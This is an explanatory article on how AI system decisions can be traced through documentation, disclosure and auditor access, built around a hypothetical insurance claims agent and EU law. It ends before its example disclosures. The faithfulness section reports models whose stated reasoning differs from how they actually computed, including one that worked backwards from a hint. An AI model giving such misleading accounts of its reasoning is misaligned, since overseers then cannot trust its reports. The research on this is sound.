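# Tracing how AI systems reach decisions through documentation, disclosure and researcher access

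## What a decision pathway is, and the three tools for tracing it

A decision pathway is the chain of data, design choices, instructions, computations and human approvals that led an AI system to a particular output or action. People trace these pathways when an outcome is disputed or something has gone wrong. For example, a claimant may want to appeal a refusal, or an engineer may want to know why an automated assistant deleted a folder. They have three tools for doing this. Documentation means the records that organisations keep while building and running a system. Disclosure means sharing selected information from those records with a particular audience. Access means letting outside researchers and evaluators examine parts of the system themselves.

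The idea predates today's chatbots. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed in *Decision Provenance* that organisations record "decision pipelines", meaning a decision's inputs, the decision itself and its effects, both during a system's design and while it runs. They worried that when data passes between organisations, no one can follow it across the boundary. A faulty sensor, for example, can trigger a series of automated actions so much later and so far away that no one connects them to it. Researchers still use the concept. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) criticises the literature for specifying what should be traceable without mapping where tracing fails in a large platform's working recommender.

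### The parts of a system, and an insurance claim

A component is any separable part of an AI system. Most current systems are built around a large language model, a program that generates text using weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Many of these systems are agents, which means they take actions to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a governance framework from Singapore, lists four components of an agent: the language model, its instructions, the tools it can call, and a memory or knowledge base. It also describes the design of the whole system around these components, which covers how agents hand work to one another, what each is allowed to do, and how people monitor them.

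Tracing needs a longer list that includes the training data, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request), any retrieval source the system searches for relevant text, the filters that block some inputs or outputs, and the logs.

In a hypothetical insurance claim for water damage, an AI agent reads the claim, retrieves the policy text, calls a separate risk-scoring model and drafts a refusal. A clerk approves the draft and the insurer sends the letter. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on its own cases. The company that supplies the agent is a provider, and the risk-scoring model may well come from a different provider.

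"How did it decide?" combines three questions. The first, about development, is how the model came to have its tendencies, such as reading exclusions broadly. The second, about run time, is what happened in this case. The third, about the organisation, is who chose to put the agent on claims and what evidence they had that it was fit for them.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) divides the process along similar lines, into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. It suggests records for each stage, including procurement contracts and the minutes of board meetings at commissioning. The approach is modelled on English administrative law, under which a court reviewing a public body generally examines whether the process was correct, not the merits of the outcome. The court can check whether irrelevant factors came into a decision by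 looking at which data people selected and fed in, without having to understand the model's arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues also argue that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in its designers' assumptions. If the insurer had bought a risk score meant for motor policies and applied it to burst pipes, even the most detailed explanation of how the score works might not reveal that.

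Someone tracing the refusal would need answers to five questions:

1. Which versions of the models, instructions and other components ran?
2. What inputs and instructions did they have?
3. What computation produced the refusal?
4. Why did the developers' training lead the model to behave this way?
5. Who approved it, meaning both this letter and the use of the agent on claims?

The other questions depend on knowing which version of the system made the decision, because rerunning the claim on a later version tests a different system. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) examines what delivery platforms, the services through which firms release and run software and AI agents, record by default. An agent's behaviour depends on its model version, instructions, tool definitions, and retrieval and runtime configuration, and any of these can change while the source code stays the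 same. Azarang reviewed the documentation of 47 platforms and found none whose default record fixes that combination with a content-addressed identity, a fingerprint computed from the content itself that changes whenever the content does. Sixteen of the 27 platforms that serve models or agents do assign version numbers, but a version number can stay the same while what it labels changes. In one pipeline that Azarang describes, the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and the one identifier that survived was the same for two different releases.

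This finding applies to default settings, as vendors' public documentation describes them, and an insurer could switch on better record-keeping. Azarang also concedes that ordinary software versioning is enough when a firm pins its model, keeps its prompts with its code, and uses fixed tools and no live retrieval. The insurance agent doesn't meet those conditions because it looks up policy text as it works.

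### What each tool can answer

All three tools took their present form recently. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first posted in 2018, proposed a structured description of a dataset's origin, contents, collection and upkeep. It borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a companion document for models, with one or two pages on intended use, test results (broken down by groups of people) and limits. System cards, which are longer reports on a released system's tests, risks and safeguards, came later, and OpenAI's reports on its GPT-4 model helped to make the name common, according to AI Usage Cards' *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) described an arrangement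 in which developers keep hold of a model and let others use it through an interface that permits only chosen operations. The aim at first was to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) applied this arrangement to the needs of outside researchers and found that lack of access often stalls their work.

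Documentation comes in two kinds. Development documentation records how people built and tested a model before use, so it bears on question 4 and on the part of question 5 about the decision to release. Deployment documentation, which includes the logs, records how an organisation configures, uses, changes and monitors a system once it is in use. It bears on questions 1 and 2 and on the clerk's approval. Neither kind covers question 3 well. A log can hold the risk score and the drafted letter, but not normally the computation that led from one to the other. It may also hold the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons before it answers or acts, but that text does not necessarily show how the model got from the score to the letter.

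Disclosure can reveal what the documentation records, except for what the discloser leaves out. The claimant might learn which facts the insurer relied on and that a person signed off. A regulator might also receive the version history and test results. Laws and templates determine some of what is disclosed, and the organisation decides the rest. Cobbe and colleagues point out that too much information, or the wrong kind, can obscure a process as effectively as disclosing nothing.

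Access is the only one of the three tools that lets an outsider examine more than what somebody chose to write down. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds a fourth, outside-the-box. In the table, activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input.

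| Kind of access | What the outsider gets | Example in the insurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, and nothing of the internals | Resubmits the claim with one fact changed, to see whether the refusal stands |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal signals, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Reads how probable an approval was at the point where the draft turned to refusal |
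| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and architecture | Alters the activations that represent a policy exclusion and watches whether the draft changes |
| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, logs, internal documents and staff | Reads the log of the case and interviews the clerk |

Black-box access partly answers question 3. It can show that changing a fact changes the outcome, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum because the results come from the system under audit. But Casper and colleagues note that a black-box tester cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. In the insurance case, such a tester could not tell whether a refusal began in the language model or the risk score. White-box access gives the fullest answer to question 3 but does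 little for questions 4 and 5, where the useful material is training data, design decisions and people's memories.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list many things besides the model that a company could open to an auditor, including system prompts, system logs, approval emails, board minutes and interviews with staff. They warn of "abstraction error", which is judging a whole system or organisation from one part of it.

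Sources define white-box, grey-box and black-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says white-box access typically leaves it out. Brundage and colleagues put chain of thought under grey-box access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say black-box evaluators sometimes see it too. They also grade access to the model separately from information about it and from the time an evaluator has. *Beyond Release* (2025) calls for more detail about which components an outsider can reach and what the outsider may do with each. That approach seems right for the refused claim, because an evaluator with white-box access to the language model but no access to the risk score may have missed the part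 that mattered to the decision.

### Record, reason and cause

A record is what a person or system stored about an event. A reason is an explanation of why the event happened, whether given by a person or generated by the system itself. A cause is what produced the event, so changing it could have changed the outcome. In a well-run case the three agree, but this isn't guaranteed.

Suppose the insurer's log shows that the agent retrieved a clause excluding gradual leaks, the scoring model returned a high risk score, and the clerk clicked "approve". The letter cites the clause. Even if every log entry is accurate and the clause is good grounds for refusal, the agent may draft a refusal whenever the score is high and then find a clause to fit. The log records the score but not whether it affected the decision. To find out, someone has to rerun the claim with a low score, or without the clause,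 on the same versions that ran the first time.

The reason a model gives for an answer can differ from the process that produced it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the company looked inside one of its Claude models as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one roughly estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The company also says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) questions whether the addition circuits found so far reflect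 what the models really do, given that carrying is essential to addition. So even in this much-cited case, how the model computes the sum remains partly in doubt.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or trace reflects what actually produced the output. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require an explanation to identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combined, but not to list every internal operation. They recount a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internals indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint. A reader would have assumed that the derivation showed how the model reached its answer. Tests of faithfulness try to measure how often this happens.

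Records show only what their makers set out to capture. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains, and Cobbe and colleagues add that an incomplete record can mislead by making a problem appear to lie in the wrong place. In the case of the clerk's approval, a check of the kind Azarang proposes can establish that an entitled person approved the right thing at the right time. Azarang acknowledges that it does not establish whether that person considered the case or approved it as a ritual. If the clerk clears two hundred drafts an hour, the true answer to question 5 may be little more than a name.

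Evidence on how far documentation and disclosure can answer the five questions comes from the texts of rules and templates, counts of what developers publish, and experiments with people who read the documents. Evidence on researcher access and on whether a trace is accurate comes from records and surveys of who got access, experiments with auditors, tests of explanations and logs, and reports by investigators who obtained the records of real cases.

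## What laws, standards and templates require documentation to contain

Researchers wrote the first templates for AI documentation, and developers use them voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, sets the most detailed legal requirements. It places the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which serve sensitive purposes such as deciding who gets a loan, or perform safety functions in regulated products. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on. In the insurance case, the claims agent's supplier would document the agent, and the developer of the language model inside it would document the model.

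### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru and colleagues grouped a datasheet's questions into seven sections that follow the stages of a dataset's life. Under *motivation*, the creators explain why they made the dataset and who paid for it. *Composition* has the most questions, covering what each item represents, how many items there are, whether they are a sample of a larger set, what labels and errors they contain, and whether anyone could identify a person from them. *Collection process* covers how and when the creators obtained the data, what they paid the people who gathered it, and whether the people it describes knew about the collection and consented. *Preprocessing* covers cleaning and labelling, and whether the raw data still exists. The last three sections, *uses*, *distribution* and *maintenance*, cover what the dataset is suitable for, how others can get it and who maintains it.

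For the insurer's risk score, the answer about labels may matter most. If the labels were handlers' past decisions, the score was trained to predict whether a handler would refuse a claim, with wrongful refusals among its examples.

The template is voluntary, so a dataset's creators decide who sees the answers. Gebru and colleagues wrote it mainly for those creators and for people choosing a dataset. They did not intend it for tracking versions, although they say each updated dataset should come with an updated datasheet. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a few extra questions because the existing ones cover a dataset's general upkeep but not its security.

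A model card has nine sections. *Model details* includes the version and how it differs from earlier ones, which lets people match a known bug to the right model. *Intended use* includes out-of-scope uses, a field that Mitchell and colleagues compare to warning labels on toys. *Factors* lists the groups of people, instruments and conditions that might affect performance. *Metrics* gives performance measures and decision thresholds, the scores at which the model's answer changes. The other five sections are *evaluation data*, *training data*, *quantitative analyses* (the results for each group and for combinations of groups), *ethical considerations*, and *caveats and recommendations*.

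If the insurer bought a risk score meant for motor policies, the card's out-of-scope field should contain a warning against using the score on burst pipes. The card gives much less information about where the model's tendencies came from. Mitchell and colleagues concede that developers may not be able to describe the training data fully, and accept minimal details, such as the distribution of various factors in it. They also allow developers to withhold proprietary training techniques. They meant cards to accompany released models, so anyone who can get the model should be able to read its card.

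Organisations adapt the template. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Model Card*, a form for the state's registry of AI systems, adds fields for who is affected and what human review the system requires. Those fields are relevant to the clerk's approval, but they record only the review requirement, not whether anyone followed it.

### The technical file for a high-risk system

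A provider of a high-risk system must compile a technical file. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* sets out nine items:

1. A general description, with the system's purpose, its version and relation to earlier versions, the software and hardware it needs, and the instructions for deployers.
2. How the provider built it. This covers any models or tools from other companies, the system's general logic, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, its architecture, datasheets on the training data, human oversight, planned changes, cybersecurity, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
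3. How it performs and how people control it, including its accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes and the kind of input it needs.
4. Why the performance measures suit the system.
5. The provider's risk management.
6. Relevant changes that the provider makes during the system's life.
7. The technical standards that the provider applied, or what it did instead.
8. The provider's formal declaration that the system complies with EU law.
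9. The plan for monitoring performance after release.

The second item is the most useful for tracing. It requires reasons for design choices as well as a description of them, and it would show that the claims agent relies on another company's risk score. The sixth item covers only the provider's own changes, so if the insurer rewrites the agent's instructions to make it read exclusions strictly, that edit does not have to appear in the file.

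The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires providers to write the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The file is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, which check some products before sale. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. *Article 18*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after release. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, also allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, to obtain documents through the authority that supervises the market. The insurer and the claimant have no right to the file, though each receives other information under the Act.

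### The file for a general-purpose model

The developer of the language model must follow a different list, *Annex XI*, also on the Future of Life Institute's site. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to describe the model's tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size and licence. The provider must also explain how it designed and trained the model, including the reasons for key choices, where the data came from, how it selected that data, and how much computing power and energy training took. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must add their evaluation results, their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and an account of how the software components fit together.

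According to the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, the provider must give this file to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request. The provider must also give a separate set of information to companies that build on the model ("downstream providers" in the Act). Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

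The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission received in July 2025, offers a ready-made way to comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* specifies who may see each field, and it recommends a length for many of the answers. These are the fields that matter most for tracing:

| Field (recommended length) | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
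| Model name and public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models it is derived from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture (20 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Intended or prohibited uses (200 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training process (400 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision rationale (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
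| How the provider obtained and selected data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider cleaned and processed data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect bias in the data (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |

"Decision rationale" means how and why the developer made its main choices in training, so it does not directly answer the claimant's question. An entry might explain why the developer rewarded cautious readings of ambiguous documents. That would help with question 4, about why training led the model to behave this way, but the developer does not have to connect any choice to any behaviour.

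The authenticity field relates to question 1, about versions. A developer that distributes the model's files can supply a secure hash, the kind of content-based fingerprint that Azarang looked for. A developer that offers the model only as an online service can give a web address instead, but the model at that address can change while the address stays the same. The company that built the claims agent probably uses a model offered only as a service, and the field isn't available to the company in any case.

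The form has no field for evaluation results, even though Article 53 requires the documentation to include them. A different chapter of the code covers evaluations for models with systemic risk. For other models, a developer could fill in every field without recording anything about how the model performed.

The Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Transparency Chapter* adds conditions on access. Authorities must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, and can obtain only the items strictly necessary for their task. Downstream providers receive the documentation intended for them without having to ask, and normally get answers to further questions within 14 days. Signatories promise to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, but they only have to consider publishing any of the documentation.

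### Records of a system in use

A system card comes closer than other published documents to describing a working product. According to AI Usage Cards, it covers data pipelines, user interfaces, monitoring and organisational safeguards as well as the model, and is often 30 to 60 pages or longer. It also reports red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Developers mostly choose what to include, though California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish some of the same information.

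A developer writes one card for all its customers, so the card can't describe what a particular insurer did with the product. *AI Usage Cards* gives the example of a sociologist who uses GPT-4 to code interview transcripts, a use that only the sociologist can document. Some cards also don't identify a system's components. Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Data Transparency* that Meta's cards for its recommendation systems tend to mention "multiple models" without naming them.

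No single document holds the full history of versions and changes. The model card has a version field, the Annex IV file covers the provider's changes, and the code's signatories keep old copies of their forms. None of these texts requires the insurer to record when it edited the agent's instructions or replaced its library of policy documents. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, suggests that model developers also share information on how customers use their models, such as inputs, outputs and usage by region. That information could reveal patterns across many users, but it wouldn't be enough to reconstruct what happened in a single claim.

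Logs are the only documents on the list that concern individual cases. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. The article lists specific contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

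According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. Deployers have a matching duty, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control. In the insurance case, the insurer, the agent's supplier and the risk score's supplier might each hold part of the record, and Article 12 does not require a shared case number to link the parts. Logs and technical files also have different retention periods, so a claimant who appeals after eight months could find that the log of the case is gone, although the technical file must be kept for another nine years. An insurer whose customers can sue years later should arguably keep logs for longer, because the period has to suit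 the purpose. Data protection law favours shorter retention, since a claims log is full of personal information.

A technical standard could specify what goes into a log, but ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. The US standards agency NIST has proposed a voluntary standard for documenting datasets and models. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems.

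### What an agent's log needs

The risk-scoring model is simple to log because it takes one input and returns one number. A single log line with the version, input, output, threshold and time is enough to rerun it. Typical logging advice fits this kind of model. For example, the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and users' changes.

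An agent reaches its result in several steps, and each step can depend on what the previous one returned. The initial claim and the final letter therefore leave out most of the pathway. A log of the water-damage claim would also need:

- **Tool calls**, with the data the agent sent and the data it got back. If the agent gave the scoring model the wrong building type, the score could be correct for a house that isn't the claimant's.
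- **Retrieved text**, as the actual passages and the search that found them. A link to the policy document is not enough, because the insurer may have replaced the document since.
- **Messages between agents.** If one agent summarises the claim and another drafts the letter, the summary may have dropped the plumber's report.
- **Permissions** at the time. An agent that could refuse a claim or pay it, but could not refer it to a specialist, had fewer options than the letter suggests.
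- **Human approvals**, with the person's identity, the exact draft they saw, any edits, and the times they opened and approved it. Two seconds between opening and approving would say a good deal about the review.

The log should also identify the version of each component and of the agent's instructions, for the reasons Azarang gives. Article 12 does not list any of these items for a claims agent. A provider could log all of them and comply, or argue that much less is enough. Templates do not specify what to log either. AI Usage Cards quotes the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of agent products, as finding "no comparable frameworks for documenting agentic AI systems".

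### The insurance claim against the texts

The table below applies the five questions to the documents. "Answered" means a reader could get the answer for this one refusal from the required contents alone. "Partly answered" means the document would give part of the answer or narrow it down.

| Question | Datasheet | Model card | Annex IV file | Annex XI file and Model Documentation Form | System card | Article 12 log |
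|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which versions ran? | Not answered | Partly answered | Partly answered | Partly answered | Partly answered | Partly answered |
| 2. What inputs and instructions did they have? | Not answered | Not answered | Partly answered | Not answered | Not answered | Partly answered |
| 3. What computation produced the refusal? | Not answered | Partly answered | Partly answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |
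| 4. Why did training lead the model to behave this way? | Partly answered | Partly answered | Partly answered | Partly answered | Partly answered | Not answered |
| 5. Who approved the letter and the use of the agent? | Not answered | Not answered | Partly answered | Not answered | Not answered | Partly answered |

No cell reads "answered". For questions 1 and 2, this is mainly because five of the six documents describe a product, while the claimant is asking about an event. The Annex IV file can list which versions exist and what kind of input the system expects, but only a log can show which version ran on the day and what input it received. The log is marked "partly answered" because Article 12 lets the provider choose which events to record. A log with the entries listed above could fully answer questions 1 and 2 and the part of question 5 about the letter.

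Question 3 is harder to answer with better paperwork. The model card's thresholds and Annex IV's account of the system's logic might be enough to reproduce a simple risk score, but they wouldn't explain how the language model got from that score to a refusal, and no document in the table requires anyone to find out. In all five partial answers to Question 4, developers describe the data and the training, but readers have to guess which part produced a tendency to read exclusions broadly.

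For question 5, Annex IV provides names on test reports, all on the provider's side. The insurer decided to put the agent on claims, and none of these documents requires a record of who made that decision or what evidence they had. The minutes and procurement records that Cobbe and colleagues recommend would cover this.

The table also probably overstates what the law requires, because it assumes that the agent counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. For a household water-damage claim, the agent's supplier may not have to provide either an Annex IV file or an Article 12 log.

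### What applies now

As of December 2026, the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models apply, but its main rules for high-risk systems do not yet. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives the enforcement dates for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council set the later dates for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
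| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission can enforce them for models already on the market in August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
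| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its powers over developers of new general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 19* page lists these powers: Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate models, and Article 93 lets it request measures from the provider. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore demand more detail if a developer's 200 words on its training choices are too vague.

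The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even if the law classed the claims agent as high-risk, a supplier that released it in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could avoid the requirements for the file and the logs indefinitely.

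Supervision is also split. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. When the agent and the language model come from unrelated companies, as in the insurance example, a national authority would supervise the agent and the Commission would supervise the model. An investigator who needed both files would have to deal with both supervisors.

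### Comparable or detailed

The form and Annex IV reflect different ideas of what documentation is for. The form has tick boxes, ranges and suggested word counts, which make models easy to compare. Annex IV lets the provider decide how much to write about the system's "general logic".

Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked on datasheets and model cards, propose four principles in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*. Documentation should be *comparable*, which requires a consistent format; *legible* to its intended readers; *actionable*, with enough detail for those readers to make a decision; and *robust*, meaning that someone keeps it up to date. They describe a trade-off between these principles. A fixed format limits how far developers can tailor a document, so it may leave out details that matter for one system. They give the example of a detector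 of cancerous cells, whose documentation should report how many cancers it misses, and a spam filter, for which overall accuracy may be enough. Using the same measure for both would make them comparable but give doctors less information than they need.

The proposed solution is a small common core, such as intended use for everything and source and licence for datasets. Further content depends on the field, and different readers get separate versions. The core helps the insurer compare risk scores before buying one. It helps less after a refusal, when the important detail may be specific to one case, such as a search tool that returned the wrong year's policy. No template can have a field for every such fault, which is a reason to keep raw logs as well as summaries.

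### Whether the documents become paperwork

One objection to all these requirements is that they produce paperwork, not safer systems. A compliance officer can fill in the file just before release without changing the product, and an authority may never ask for it. Chmielinski and colleagues support mandatory documentation but acknowledge that developers commonly write it after they finish building. By then, people have forgotten details and changing the design is expensive.

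A common argument for documentation is that writing it changes what developers do. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read every datasheet question before they collect any data, so that a question about consent can still affect how they collect it. They oppose automating datasheets for the same reason. Winecoff (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, argues that producing documentation "might" lead practitioners to decide differently about how far to reduce potential harms. The templates alone can't confirm this hypothesis about behaviour.

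The reply is more convincing for some fields than for others. A developer can't honestly fill in a model card's results for each group without testing the model on each group, so that field prompts testing that might not otherwise happen. But a developer can write a paragraph of ethical considerations in an afternoon without running any tests. Annex IV's signed test reports are more like the group results, because a named person has to take responsibility for them. Timing also matters, and the law is looser about it than the researchers' advice. Article 11 requires the file before the system goes on the market, so a provider can comply by writing it in the final week.

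## What different audiences are told

Technical files and logs mostly stay inside the organisations that write them. Everyone else learns about a system from disclosures, which vary by audience. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that a company should start with the decision its reader has to make and then look for information that could change that decision. Benchmark scores, for example, may help a customer choose between products but are unlikely to be much use to an investor. Disclosure rules roughly follow this logic, though most audiences still miss some information they could have used.

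### Regulators

Regulators decide whether to investigate a company, order changes or impose a fine, and they usually have the widest rights to information. The AI Act gives authorities access to technical files and logs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also lets data protection authorities demand any personal data and other information they need for their work. The GDPR binds their staff to secrecy even after they leave the job, so companies have less reason to withhold commercially sensitive details.

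The limits are mostly practical. A regulator has to know what to ask for, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Act's July 2026 amendment, reports that several EU countries had still not appointed the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems. The insurance supervisor might be the first to take an interest in the refused water-damage claim. *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), from the EU's insurance supervisor EIOPA, lists faster claims handling among the benefits of AI and limited explainability among its risks.

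### Businesses that build on a system or use it

The company that supplies the claims agent has to decide whether a language model suits the job. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the model's developer must tell the company. The list includes basic facts about the model and its training data, which authorities also receive, as well as the tools needed to build the model into a product and the maximum length of an input. The length limit matters because if a policy document exceeds it, the agent may have read only part of the document.

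Annex XII does not mention evaluation results or the reasons for training choices, which the developer must disclose only to authorities. The supplier therefore learns what inputs the model accepts but rather little about how it behaves. The supplier has to test the model to find out whether it interprets exclusions broadly.

The insurer must decide whether to buy the agent, which claims to give it, and when a clerk should overrule it. For high-risk systems, the Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and what could reduce it, known risks, human oversight, planned changes and maintenance. They must also explain, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Some of the requirements most relevant to a disputed refusal are conditional. The provider must describe performance for particular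 groups only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". A provider whose agent can't explain its drafts could argue that it has nothing to describe. Signed test reports and the reasons for design choices stay in the technical file.

Even these instructions are probably not compulsory for a household claims agent. In *Essential Services*, a page of examples, the Commission leaves even health insurance claims outside the high-risk category, because checking a claim against policy terms differs from assessing risk or setting a price. This could change, since the Commission's wider guidance on classification, published in May 2026, is a draft. For now, an insurer that wants the information Article 13 covers has to require it in the contract.

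### People affected by a decision

Someone who receives a refusal must decide whether to accept it, correct a fact or challenge it. According to *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian social ministry manual for businesses, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's highest court clarified how much information this right requires.

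The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This information suggested that her credit was very good, even though the operator had refused her. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK also needed the data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

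The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard, requiring the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The duty applies even when the system is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. They also held that, if the actual profiling differed from what CK had been told, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the actual result.

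The words "actually applied" make this standard hard to meet. If the insurer's letter cites a clause on gradual leaks, but the agent refused because of a high risk score, the letter describes a procedure that the insurer did not apply. The suggestion about different data is also practical, since it only requires rerunning the case. Its weakness is that the company picks which facts to change. It could truthfully report that a newer boiler would have led to payment, but omit that ignoring two earlier claims would have too.

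Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret excused it from explaining more, and Austrian law as a rule denied access that would expose one. The Court ruled that a country can't settle the matter in advance. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the competent authority or court. That body, rather than the company, then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. CK might still never see the formula.

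The water-damage claimant faces a further obstacle because the right applies, at a minimum, to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a clerk approved this one. The claimant could reply that guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities treat token human involvement as no involvement, which matters if the clerk clears two hundred drafts an hour. The claimant could also cite an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that the Court treated a probability score as an automated decision in itself when a third party "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, the risk score's supplier might owe the claimant an explanation, although a household insurance score is quite different from a credit score.

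The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which applies even if a clerk approved the decision. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision based on its output. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that campaigned for the article, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision. But the article covers only high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that for these reasons Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. Going by the Commission's examples, the article would cover a credit score used to decide on a phone contract, much like CK's, but not the insurance claim.

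The text of *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu delays the high-risk rules but not Article 86. The right in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it's hard to see how anyone could rely on it before the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

### One refusal, three disclosures

Suppose the insurer reruns the water-damage claim and finds that the risk score, not the clause, drove the refusal. All the details below are invented. A good disclosure to the claimant would be short and would point to things the claimant can contest:

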